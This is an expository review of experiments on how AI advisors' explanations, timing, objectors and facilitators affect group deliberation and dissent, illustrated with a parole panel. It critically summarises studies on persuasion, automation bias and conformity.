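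A language model can also write a fluent paragraph in support of a verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes the *plausibility* of such a text (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its *faithfulness* (how well it matches the way the model reached its answer). Suppose the model relied mostly on the man's age but wrote about his burglaries. A panel that refuted the point about burglaries would wrongly believe it had undermined the estimate.

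An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. If it mentions that the prisoner lost his last two jobs within a month, and the file confirms this, the fact is evidence about him whether or not it influenced the model's advice. Faithfulness matters when a panel is deciding how far to trust the advisor, but to decide about the prisoner, the panel needs reasons it can check.

### How a lone member can win

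In the hidden-profile experiment by Stasser and Titus, a lone dissenter almost never won. Groups behave very differently when an argument can prove an answer right. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports experiments with a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

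In one experiment, 98 Swiss students answered alone and then discussed the puzzle in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member convinced colleagues who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started out wrong. The researchers excluded a twelfth group, which had a solver but rejected the standard answer because some people, such as widowers, may be neither "married" nor "not married".

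Solvers might have persuaded others by sounding confident, so Trouche and colleagues also gave individuals written arguments that showed no sign of the writer's confidence. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and nearly all of those could then justify it. Nobody who started with the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for the wrong one. People who were very confident in their wrong answer were just as likely to change it as those who were less confident.

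The researchers then altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one of 26 people accepted it. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to give a panel reasons, because readers rejected a bad argument that looked just like a good one.

French ten-year-olds were an exception on one problem, in which a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children answered €10. Of 13 groups that included a child with the right answer, only eight adopted it, and confident children often persuaded the group even when they were wrong. On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of 15 such groups adopted the right answer. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the children who solved the stamp problem could show their own sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other one. A group member who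 disagrees with an AI may face the same difficulty if she can argue well for her own view but can't rebut the AI's argument.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. An AI that gives a correct but surprising verdict without an argument may likewise fail to convince a panel.

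Parole decisions can rarely be proved right. The psychologist can say that recent treatment matters more than old burglaries, but a colleague can accept every fact she cites and still weigh them differently. Reasons should help a minority most when they expose a plain mistake. For example, if the AI gives "no job offer" as a reason, a member who has seen the offer letter can recognize the error.

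According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves performance when members have common incentives but different views. Mercier explains this by a difference between producing arguments and evaluating them. The more opinions conflict, the more time people spend evaluating arguments, and the better the outcome. If an AI's reasons bring everyone to the same view before the meeting, members may spend the discussion producing more support for it.

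### Two sentences of moral philosophy

An experiment on moral choices suggests that it may take little to bring people to the same view. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five others. A control group answered without any influence. The other participants first heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against what people normally choose. One group heard them from six actors on a video call, and another from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. A third group heard the same kind of voice add a one- or two-sentence justification based on a principle such as minimizing harm.

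Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as an average distance, with lower values meaning more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI's answers alone and 1.23 for answers with a justification, which is a large difference. The average for the human majority was 1.12. This was not significantly different from the result for the AI with justifications, and the researchers treat the two as equivalent. But with about 40 people in each group, the true gap could be as large as the one between the AI with and without justifications.

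The human group and the AI with justifications seemed to influence participants differently. Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. Spoken answers differed from the written ones in 56% of cases in the human group, but in under 3% with the AI. This suggests that people in the human group were going along with the others without believing them. One participant who had followed the AI's lead said "I felt that the authorship was mine". In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the pressure from people looks normative and the effect of the AI's reasons looks informational. The two could combine on a panel if the AI's reasons privately convinced two members and the third then gave in to those two.

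The experiment doesn't show that the justifications misled anyone. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so someone who changes her mind after hearing a relevant principle may be thinking well. The researchers would have needed a version with bad justifications, like the altered puzzle, to find out whether people responded to the argument or merely to the presence of one. The published comparison also leaves out the control group, so it can't show how small the effect of the bare answers was. Finally, the paper takes its baseline from the control group's answers but counts closeness to that baseline as conformity, which is hard to make sense of when the scripted answers were meant to oppose the usual ones.

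Participants had nobody to discuss the AI's advice with. The result still matters for panels, because weighing a mistaken release against a mistaken refusal is also a moral question. An advisor that adds a sentence about protecting the public to its estimate could change the level of risk at which members refuse release, as well as their view of the risk.

### More words, more confidence

Much of the text that a language model adds to an answer may persuade people simply because it is there. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, working alone, to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability that the model assigned to the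 answer.

In one set of experiments, researchers varied the length of the AI's explanations. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and a short one had 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

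Long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The models' own probabilities scored about 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

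Participants were better at judging the model's answers when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence. The researchers found this by selecting the trials in which the two happened to match. However, on the multiple-choice questions, the matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

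This lack of knowledge may explain why the results differ so much from those for the Linda puzzle. Anyone can check the argument about Linda in a few seconds, but a layperson can't check a paragraph about physics or law and has to go by how it sounds. The 2026 experiment by Cohen and colleagues is consistent with this, since an AI's written explanations helped people with logic questions, where a reader can follow each step. A parole panel can check a claim about the prisoner's record, but not a claim about how strongly a missing job offer predicts burglary.

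### Evidence without a verdict

A designer could have the AI give its reasons without a verdict. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people in Britain, who each worked alone. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. The advice came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time.

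To analyze the results, Benk and Miller used two measures from *signal detection theory*. *Sensitivity* is how well people tell cases with a theme from cases without one. The *criterion* is how much evidence they want before they say that a theme is present. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person detects and *F* the share of cases without a theme in which she reports one anyway. Then

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

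where *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A negative criterion means that the person says yes readily. Two invented parole panels, each of which judges 100 men who will reoffend and 100 who won't, show why it helps to have both measures.

| | Quick to predict reoffending | Slow to predict reoffending |
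|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders correctly predicted | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Harmless men wrongly flagged | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.16 | 0.16 |

The panels are equally accurate and equally good at distinguishing harmless men from those who would reoffend. But one keeps ten more harmless men in prison, and the other releases ten more who reoffend.

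In the experiment, neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the five conditions, but the criterion did.

| What participants received | Criterion, compared with no AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | Yes |
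| Evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation | −0.09 | No |

The shift was largest when a recommendation came with an explanation. It also grew from the rounds with feedback to those without, whether participants saw an explanation or only a recommendation. People who knew more about this kind of task were better at it, but their criterion was no different.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which may be too harsh. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme (a criterion of about 1.16), so the recommendations moved people toward the neutral point of zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often themes were present and which error is worse. The evidence that leaving out a recommendation prevents the shift is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates of −0.19 and −0.09 each have a standard error of 0.06 and the difference could easily be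 chance.

The result is still a warning for panels. When members agree that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, they set a criterion for their decisions, and an explained recommendation might shift it without anybody noticing. But leaving out the recommendation made decisions slower. Participants who had only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation.

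### Explaining the doubt, or showing the documents

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; reprinted in the thesis on varied explanations) compared explanations of an AI's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty. In the experiment, 208 people working alone looked at claims that an AI had judged true or false, and decided for each claim whether to use the AI's prediction or ask for more research. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open the two documents the AI had relied on.

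Some participants read why the AI had reached its verdict. Others read which passages in the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the AI's certainty. A control group saw the verdict and the percentage without an explanation. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful and to reduce over-reliance, but their main finding was that participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whatever explanation they had read and whether the AI was right or wrong.

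Participants checked the documents less when they had an explanation, though they went back to the documents if the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while less trusting participants tended to use the documents. On a panel, this difference could help if a skeptical member read the documents and told the others what was in them. But if all the members trusted the AI, they might not open the documents at all.

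Making the documents easy to reach probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the AI gave links to its sources, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. Explaining the AI's uncertainty might suit a panel better than explaining its verdict, because "the two reports disagree about his drug use" gives members a question to settle, though participants in this experiment had no colleagues to discuss it with.

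### Discussing one reason at a time

Accepting or rejecting an AI's verdict as a whole is a clumsy response for people who agree with only some of its reasons. For *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system called Deliberative AI that lets a person discuss each reason separately. They tested it on graduate admissions. The user states how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers an applicant's chances. The AI then shows its own figures, and the two discuss where they differ. The AI's figures come from a simple statistical model, and GPT-3.5 handles the conversation.

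The AI can revise its figure by taking a weighted average of its own figure, with weight 1 − *U*, and the user's, with weight *S*. *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the user's argument, both from 0 to 1. The language model scores the argument on points such as logic, relevance and evidence. Suppose the AI's estimate is that an applicant's grades add 13 points, and the user's is that they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.4, the AI's new figure is (0.8 × 13 − 0.4 × 5) / 1.2, or 7 points.

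Ma and colleagues compared the system with a conventional one that showed the AI's figures without discussion. They analyzed the answers of 153 people, some of whom worked without any AI. Each person judged four applicants whom the researchers had chosen because they were hard for both people and the model. Accuracy was 60% with Deliberative AI and 52% with the conventional system. Over-reliance was lower with Deliberative AI (47% versus 65%), while under-reliance was nearly the same (32% versus 29%). The accuracy of people working without AI fell between that of the two AI groups and did not differ significantly from either.

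The benefit came from rejecting bad advice, which was common because the AI was right only about half the time. If the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance held for an AI that was right in 80% of cases, accuracy would be about 65% with discussion and 64% without. Discussion of this kind is therefore most useful in doubtful cases. A current language model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, and this could help users find mistakes or make them give in more often.

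On a panel, this design would create a new risk of counting the same opinion twice. Once the AI has moved from 13 points to 7 because of what the psychologist told it, its figure partly reflects her view. If the chair treats the psychologist and the AI as two separate sources that roughly agree, he gives her opinion too much weight. The panel could avoid this by keeping the AI's original figures in view.

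### Eight groups and an employment algorithm

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, observed real groups using explanations of an AI system. Eight groups of three to five people, and 12 individuals, considered whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company had developed it for the agency, which never used it. Participants could consult 36 cards with questions and answers about the algorithm's data, calculations, use and political background. They were judging the system itself, not a person it had assessed, so the study shows how groups argue over explanations but can't measure how much they defer to its verdicts.

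In two groups, an account of the system's inputs became an argument against using it. In one, three of the four members privately favored the system at first. One of them then read the cards on how it weighted personal characteristics and told the others that it favored men over women and counted caring duties only against women. A colleague replied, "Those are strong arguments". The group rejected the system, and all four members voted against it in an anonymous ballot afterward. The other group compared two examples on a card, in which the system gave a woman with a degree and IT skills a 30% chance of finding work and a man with only compulsory schooling 52%.

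By contrast, a third group approved the system unanimously, although three of its four members had initially opposed it. One member agreed "because I want an overall solution" and said that this was not a change of mind. Another said yes while still leaning toward no. Schmude and colleagues see this as a search for harmony, though they hesitate to call it full groupthink. Both members also voted yes in the anonymous ballot, which makes that interpretation less certain. The discussion may have persuaded them more than they admitted, or they may have felt bound by what they had just said aloud. The group had mostly read cards about the data, so it missed much of the information on weights that had changed minds elsewhere.

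One group argued over whether any set of facts could represent a job-seeker fairly, and its members remained divided. A majority voted against the system, but one member who had initially opposed it voted for it in the later ballot. Two groups of mostly unemployed people, who had the most at stake, found the cards hard to use and largely gave up on them, with one member saying that everything had already been said.

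Even with explanations, the groups did worse than individuals on factual questions about a fictional job-seeker. Individuals often calculated his exact score, which no group did, but they missed hearing other people's views. The study had few groups, and none discussed the system without the cards, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. It does show that the same explanations can give one group material for an argument without starting one in another.

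### When reasons help a panel argue

These experiments suggest several conditions under which stated reasons are more likely to prompt argument than settle it. The evidence from real groups mostly comes from groups solving puzzles without an AI, and most of the evidence on AI explanations comes from people working alone.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Members can check the argument themselves | Trouche and colleagues | Individuals and real groups, without an AI |
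| A dissenter can explain why the other answer is wrong | The stamp problem | Real groups of children, without an AI |
| Members want the same result but start with different views | Hidden-profile and reasoning research | Real groups, without an AI |
| Members read the reasons that matter and feel free to object | Schmude and colleagues | Real groups, without a comparison |
| The documents behind the verdict are easy to reach | Warren and colleagues | Individuals only |
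| The AI gives evidence without a recommendation | Benk and Miller | Individuals only |
| The explanation is no longer than it needs to be | Steyvers and colleagues | Individuals only |
| Members can challenge the AI on each point | Ma and colleagues | Individuals only |

Researchers could test how panels use an AI's reasons by giving each panel the same AI verdict with sound reasons, with unsound reasons that look similar, or with no reasons. If panels followed the verdict equally often with sound and unsound reasons, they would be treating the reasons only as a signal to agree.

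## Dissent: when the advice arrives and who argues against it

Reasons give a panel something to argue about, but members who already agree with the AI may not argue. An organization can also change how the meeting runs by collecting members' votes before they see the advice, asking someone to argue against it, or having a second AI question the group. These measures are meant to protect *dissent*, which means open disagreement with the majority, the AI or both.

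The experiments below can't show whether these changes in procedure protect dissent better than a change of format, such as replacing "will reoffend" with "62%", because none of them varied the form of an AI's estimate. Most researchers who did vary the form studied people working alone, whereas the evidence on procedure comes from groups whose members talked or typed to one another.

### Sincere, assigned and artificial dissent

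Suppose an AI advisor predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, the psychologist predicts that he won't, and each is right 70% of the time. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the AI and the psychologist err independently, the chance that he will reoffend is 50%, even before she gives a reason. Her disagreement is evidence because she would probably have agreed with the AI if his file had looked worse.

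Now suppose the chair has asked her to play *devil's advocate*, which means arguing against the prevailing view whether or not she agrees with it. She would have objected in any case, so the panel learns nothing from the objection alone. The chance stays at 70% unless her arguments lower it. The same applies to an *AI objector*, a language model instructed to challenge the group or the AI advisor.

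Role-played dissent may also produce weaker arguments, because someone who doesn't hold a view may miss the most persuasive case for it. Research on sincere and role-played dissent by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) predates AI advisors. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes such work as finding that dissent is most powerful when it comes from people who believe what they say, and that role-playing has trouble reproducing this. Other studies, however, credit devil's advocates with making groups re-examine their assumptions and reach better decisions.

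People who play devil's advocate may worry about whether the group will still accept them. The main attraction of an AI objector is that it has no such worry. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could also offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but a model told what to oppose is still an assigned advocate.

### Advice first or discussion first

If advice arrives late, members can disagree with one another before the AI gives them all the same answer. Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested this in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, the small Italian study mentioned earlier, which found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. They had 46 master's students solve 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two worked alone with an AI, and the others formed teams of four. The AI was a mock chatbot with prepared answers and explanations. It was right on 13 puzzles (68.4%), including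 the first nine, so students had reason to trust it by the time it made a mistake.

Everyone began each puzzle by writing down a private answer and a confidence rating. Some teams then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. The others talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's and had one more minute to reconsider.

| Share of puzzles right | Saw the advice first | Talked first |
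|---|---|---|
| Members' private answers, weighted by confidence | 57.9% | 50% |
| Team's answer before the advice | Not applicable | 57.9% |
| Team's final answer | 78.95% | 75% |

Both kinds of team had higher final scores than the AI, but not significantly so, while students working alone with it had a final score of 69.1%. The teams that talked first relied on the AI less. They gave up fewer right answers because of bad advice, but they also kept more wrong answers when the advice was good.

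This result does not establish that advice should come first. The paper reports six teams, but its statistics imply seven, of which three saw the advice first and four talked first. The final gap of four points is less than one puzzle per team. Even if every puzzle counted as an independent observation, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. The teams' private answers had also differed by eight points, before the order of events could have had any effect.

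Teams that saw the advice first had twice as long to discuss it, while the others had committed to a joint answer before seeing it. The later teams' lower reliance on the AI could therefore reflect the order, the commitment or the lack of time. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion hardened these teams' views, but they acknowledge that the teams had only a minute to take the AI into account. A fairer test would give both kinds of team the same time with the advice and use many more teams.

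### The case for voting privately

All the students answered privately first, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see advice before they have formed a view. A group still has good reason to record votes before showing the advice. If the psychologist has written "release" and later votes to refuse, the chair can ask what changed her mind. She might name a fact from the file, or realize that only the AI's answer had moved her. Without the earlier vote, nobody would know there had been a disagreement to discuss.

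A private vote may also make people harder to sway, as writing down an answer first did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. A member who has read the file needs only a minute to write down a probability and a vote.

The drawback is that people may defend a written opinion longer than it deserves. This could get worse if the chair reads the votes aloud at the start, because the discussion then begins with preferences instead of facts, and groups that begin that way are much less likely to solve a hidden profile. A panel could keep the votes sealed until its members have gone through the evidence, though none of the experiments here tried that with an AI advisor.

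### Preparing to meet the other side

Members could also use the time before the meeting to examine their own reasoning. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 people in the United States discussed a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason, but gave no verdict. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

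The researchers then used a language model to score each message for qualities such as how well it justified a claim and whether it respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that used the chatbot scored above the median control group. Written reflection produced no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. People reflecting alone may have rehearsed arguments for what they already believed.

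Li and colleagues found that the chatbot benefited the 303 groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy. They found no benefit in the 88 one-sided groups, but with so few groups split among three conditions, they could have missed a small effect. If the pattern is real, this kind of reflection helps people handle an existing disagreement but doesn't create one, so a parole panel whose members all lean toward refusal would gain little from it.

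The same model scored the messages and ran the chatbot, so its scores might favor the style of reasoning that the chatbot encouraged, though the researchers checked them against another model and human ratings. The policies also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that discussion improved but not whether decisions did.

The chatbot also affected people's opinions. After the reflection stage, 30% of those who used it had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average size of the change was about the same in every condition. An organization that wanted to record its members' original views would therefore have to collect their votes before any such conversation, even with a chatbot that tries to be neutral.

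### An AI that argues with the AI

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied on AI more than individuals did. They then tested whether an AI that raised objections could make groups more selective about relying on AI advice. They recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups and predicted whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members made a private prediction, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat room and then voted, with the majority's prediction becoming the group's.

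The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offenses from its training data. In the cases that groups judged, it was right 37.5% of the time about these defendants and 62.5% of the time about everyone else. Participants had little chance to discover this, because they had practiced on cases in which RiskComp was right 75% of the time and every Black defendant had a long record.

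The objector was GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most members had held at the start. The static version posted three short criticisms when the discussion opened and then stopped. The interactive version checked each message and replied with a challenge of a sentence or two if it classified the writer as both analyzing the case and agreeing with the view it had to oppose.

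| Objector | Number of groups | Result, compared with 24 groups that had no objector |
|---|---|---|
| Static, against RiskComp | 28 | Groups followed right predictions slightly more often (*p* = 0.062) |
| Interactive, against RiskComp | 28 | Groups were more accurate (*p* = 0.047) |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | No clear effect |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | No clear effect |

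The gain in accuracy was roughly seven percentage points at most, and the data are compatible with anything from almost nothing to about 13 points. The *p*-value also overstates the evidence for this gain, because with four objectors there is roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one will produce a result this strong even if none of them works. None of the four significantly reduced over-reliance, the problem that prompted the experiment.

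The interactive objector also helped mainly with defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, and not reliably with those in its blind spot, where groups most needed help. It had RiskComp's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained the model. Because it opposed good and bad predictions alike, only the content of its questions could help groups tell them apart. A static objector asked one group, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question, but the group had no way to answer it.

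By contrast, a dissenting AI on a panel, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, has made its own prediction, so its disagreement is evidence about the case. A second advisor trained on different data might therefore challenge RiskComp more usefully than a model that always objects.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that objecting to the majority failed because GPT-3.5 couldn't argue persuasively for the minority, or because members felt threatened and talked less. Groups did have shorter discussions when the interactive objector challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp. But the researchers didn't establish that accuracy depends on whether the objector challenges the AI or the majority. The difference was not quite significant, and only 17 groups had an interactive objector that challenged the majority.

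Members wrote about 200 more words when an interactive objector challenged RiskComp than when no objector did. The chat logs show some useful interventions. One objector pointed out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile, and others asked for evidence or invited particular members to speak. But objectors also repeated themselves and asked about facts that nobody had, and one participant eventually wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

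Groups with the interactive objector to RiskComp were the most accurate, but they thought the least of their own work. On a five-point scale, their members rated their performance at 4.1, compared with 4.4 in groups with the static objector. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without an objector. Constant argument may be unpleasant even when it helps. An organization that dropped a procedure because members felt they were doing badly could lose the one that produced the most accurate decisions.

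RiskComp gave every group the same kind of prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an objector does more for a group than a probability would. To find out, researchers would need to compare four kinds of group, given either a verdict or a probability, with or without an objector. An objector might matter less to a group that reads "55%", because the number already gives members a reason to doubt the answer.

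### A junior member among seniors

A junior doctor or a new board member may risk much more by disagreeing than strangers of equal status in a chat room. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recreated this power imbalance with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favored safe choices and the junior's favored bold ones. Until the end, everyone believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

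The groups chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. They completed one task without AI and the other with one of two systems based on GPT-4o. The first posted a gentle counterargument to the emerging majority view after every eight messages. The second did the same but also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. The AI's other counterarguments were meant to disguise the junior's, so that the seniors wouldn't suspect that somebody disagreed.

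| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

*Psychological safety* here means feeling free to disagree with the group. Counterarguments from the AI barely changed it, but made juniors feel less marginalized and more satisfied. The channel that Lee and colleagues designed to protect juniors made them feel less safe and more marginalized than they did with no AI.

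Interviews suggest why. Seniors often paid little attention to what the AI posted, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". Juniors lost nothing when the group ignored a counterargument the AI had generated itself, but when the AI posted a junior's sincere opinion, the junior watched the group dismiss it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. Juniors also had to decide what to tell the AI while keeping up with the discussion, then wait until it was due to post.

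The seniors had some justification for ignoring the AI. They knew that it would object regularly, so they learned very little from another objection. Relaying a member's sincere objection through the AI made it look routine, when it should have counted as evidence. A panel that wants to protect a nervous member might do better with an anonymous note identified as coming from a member. That would reveal that somebody disagrees, which could be dangerous in a small group, but it would give the others a reason to take the objection seriously.

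Neither system gave juniors much power over the outcome. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Juniors typed more when they could use the relay, but the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each system, and their opinions came partly from their role instructions, so people with more at stake might respond differently. The tasks also had no right answer, so a decision in the seniors' favor wasn't necessarily a bad one.

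### Facilitators that steer

An AI can guide a discussion without taking a side, for example by summarizing what people have said or inviting quiet members to speak. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested such facilitators in two studies at Google DeepMind with a total of 879 people. In each of three rounds, members of three-person groups privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it in a chat room for five minutes and then divided it again. Their answers determined how the researchers donated $7,200.

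The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. In the second, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarized the discussion and one with an AI that watched for specific problems, such as agreement without reasons. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study. The median group in the first round already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion, which left little room for improvement.

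More agreement would not have shown that facilitation helped dissent, either. The agreement score would have risen just as much if the facilitator had made a lone member give in as if it had helped the group resolve a real dispute. Members also had a reason to settle their differences, because the researchers had told them that groups with greater agreement would have more say over the donations.

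Facilitation changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators turned splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, into anchors by repeating them. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the exact figures need a fresh test. Still, a parole panel could plausibly face the same risk. If one member says "80%" and the facilitator includes that number in every summary, it may gain influence even if no one else has come to support it.

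Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages remained just as unevenly distributed among members, and people wrote slightly fewer of them when an AI was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be a little strong, because a member can feel heard when someone acknowledges her point, even if she doesn't speak more often. But the result means that asking members whether everyone had a say is a poor way to measure how evenly they participated.

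### More facts, but no better decisions

A facilitator that brings out hidden facts might create useful disagreement in a group that agrees because its members haven't heard one another's evidence. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested this with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The researchers distributed 30 facts so that the full set favored one city, Eldoron, while each member's own share favored another, Myloria.

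Some groups had no help, some saw a message at the start that encouraged everyone to share information, and some had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew any facts about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons and often called on members by name.

| Share of groups | No facilitator | Message at the start | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
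|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favored Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and more of them heard from every member. But there is no sign that the facilitator improved their decisions. It may not have hurt them either, since the differences in the last row are not statistically significant.

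The facts that came out often favored Eldoron, but groups still chose another city. Their choices followed the information about Myloria, which every member had favored from the start, more closely than the information about its rivals. This fits the earlier research in which members judged new facts by their initial preference. The facilitator brought out the facts for Eldoron, but no member had started with information that favored it or was already committed to arguing for it. The most successful groups in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did have a member whose own information favored the right answer from the start.

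### When the AI has a reason to disagree

An AI with enough information to identify the right answer can fill that gap. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 student teams a hidden-profile task in which they chose a pilot from four candidates. Some teams consisted of three people without AI. In others, three people worked with Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had all the members' information and recommended the right candidate. In the rest, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the information a third member would have had and recommended a wrong candidate. Teams weren't told how much information Alex had.

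Teams with the fully informed Alex made more accurate decisions than teams without AI, but teams with the partly informed Alex did not. Eight of the 28 teams with the partly informed Alex chose the right candidate, as did seven of the 25 teams without AI. In all eight, and in six of the seven, at least one member had privately preferred that candidate before the discussion. Teams with the fully informed Alex didn't need such a member to succeed. Alex acted as a well-informed, sincere dissenter, because its recommendation contradicted what most members believed and it could list the facts behind it.

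Teams predictably do better when someone tells them the right answer and the reasons for it. The results for the partly informed Alex are more relevant to a panel whose advisor hasn't seen all the evidence. These teams discussed more information per person than any others, but they still tended to choose a candidate that a member had preferred from the start. They also mistrusted Alex, which gave them accurate facts but the wrong recommendation, and any team that dismissed the facts along with the recommendation lost evidence it needed.

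The parole panel is in a similar position, because its advisor hasn't seen the employer's letter or the treatment report. With those papers, the advisor could make an informed objection instead of agreeing with the members. If the panel can't share them, perhaps for privacy reasons, it has to rely on the chair and the psychologist to bring up what the AI hasn't seen.
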